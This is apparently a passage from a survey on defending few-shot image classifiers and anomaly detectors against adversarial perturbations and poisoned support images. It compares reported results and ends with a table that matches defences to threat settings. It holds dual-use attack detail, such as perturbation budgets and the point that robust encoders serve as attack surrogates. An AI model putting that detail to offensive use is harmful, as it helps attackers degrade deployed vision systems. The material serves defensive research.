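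*ANROT-HELANet* (2025) reports resilience up to ε = 0.30. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about 77/255, which is nearly ten times the budget in the table above and enough to remove most of an image's contrast. A tester should confirm this result with AutoAttack and an adaptive attack before relying on it.

These methods train small encoders from scratch, which users of CLIP or DINOv2 can rarely do. *Learning What Not to Learn* (2026) instead tunes prompts for CLIP-like models on perturbed images. Averaged over 11 datasets, its score on a measure called H was 20.0% with one image per class, 24.8% with four and 30.1% with 16. These scores can't be compared directly with the accuracies above, but they suggest that robustness is still hard to achieve with so few images.

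*Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) tested a related task, in which a detector learns from a few normal images and flags abnormal ones. PGD cut the detector's AUROC from above 75% to between 21% and 34%. With four normal images, the defence raised it to 76.2%, 61.8% and 59.4% on three datasets, and the last two are not far above the 50% expected by chance.

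### Matching the defence to the situation

A robust encoder also makes a better surrogate for attacking other models, so a developer who trains one has a reason not to publish it.

| Situation | Defence the evidence favours | Cost and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Public encoder, some untrusted support images, clean queries | FCert with at least three images per class; LeFCert if the encoder is CLIP | Almost no extra computation; no guarantee once most images of a class are perturbed |
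| Private encoder, some untrusted support images, clean queries | FCert, because secrecy guarantees nothing | The same |
| Any encoder, most images of a class from one untrusted source | New images from several sources; otherwise the filtering detector, or class names alone with CLIP | Time to collect images; attackers may evade the detector, and class names alone may be less accurate |
| Private encoder, trusted support images, perturbed queries | RESISTANCE, or its single-step version | About 9 points of clean accuracy and 5 to 17 hours of training for a small encoder; about half of queries still fail at ε = 8 on miniImageNet |
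| Public encoder, trusted support images, perturbed queries | A smaller, adversarially trained encoder if it is accurate enough; otherwise adversarial prompt tuning for CLIP | Lower clean accuracy with the small encoder; weak evidence for prompt tuning |
| Any encoder, untrusted support images and perturbed queries | FCert on top of an adversarially trained encoder | The costs of both; the papers on these defences don't test them together |
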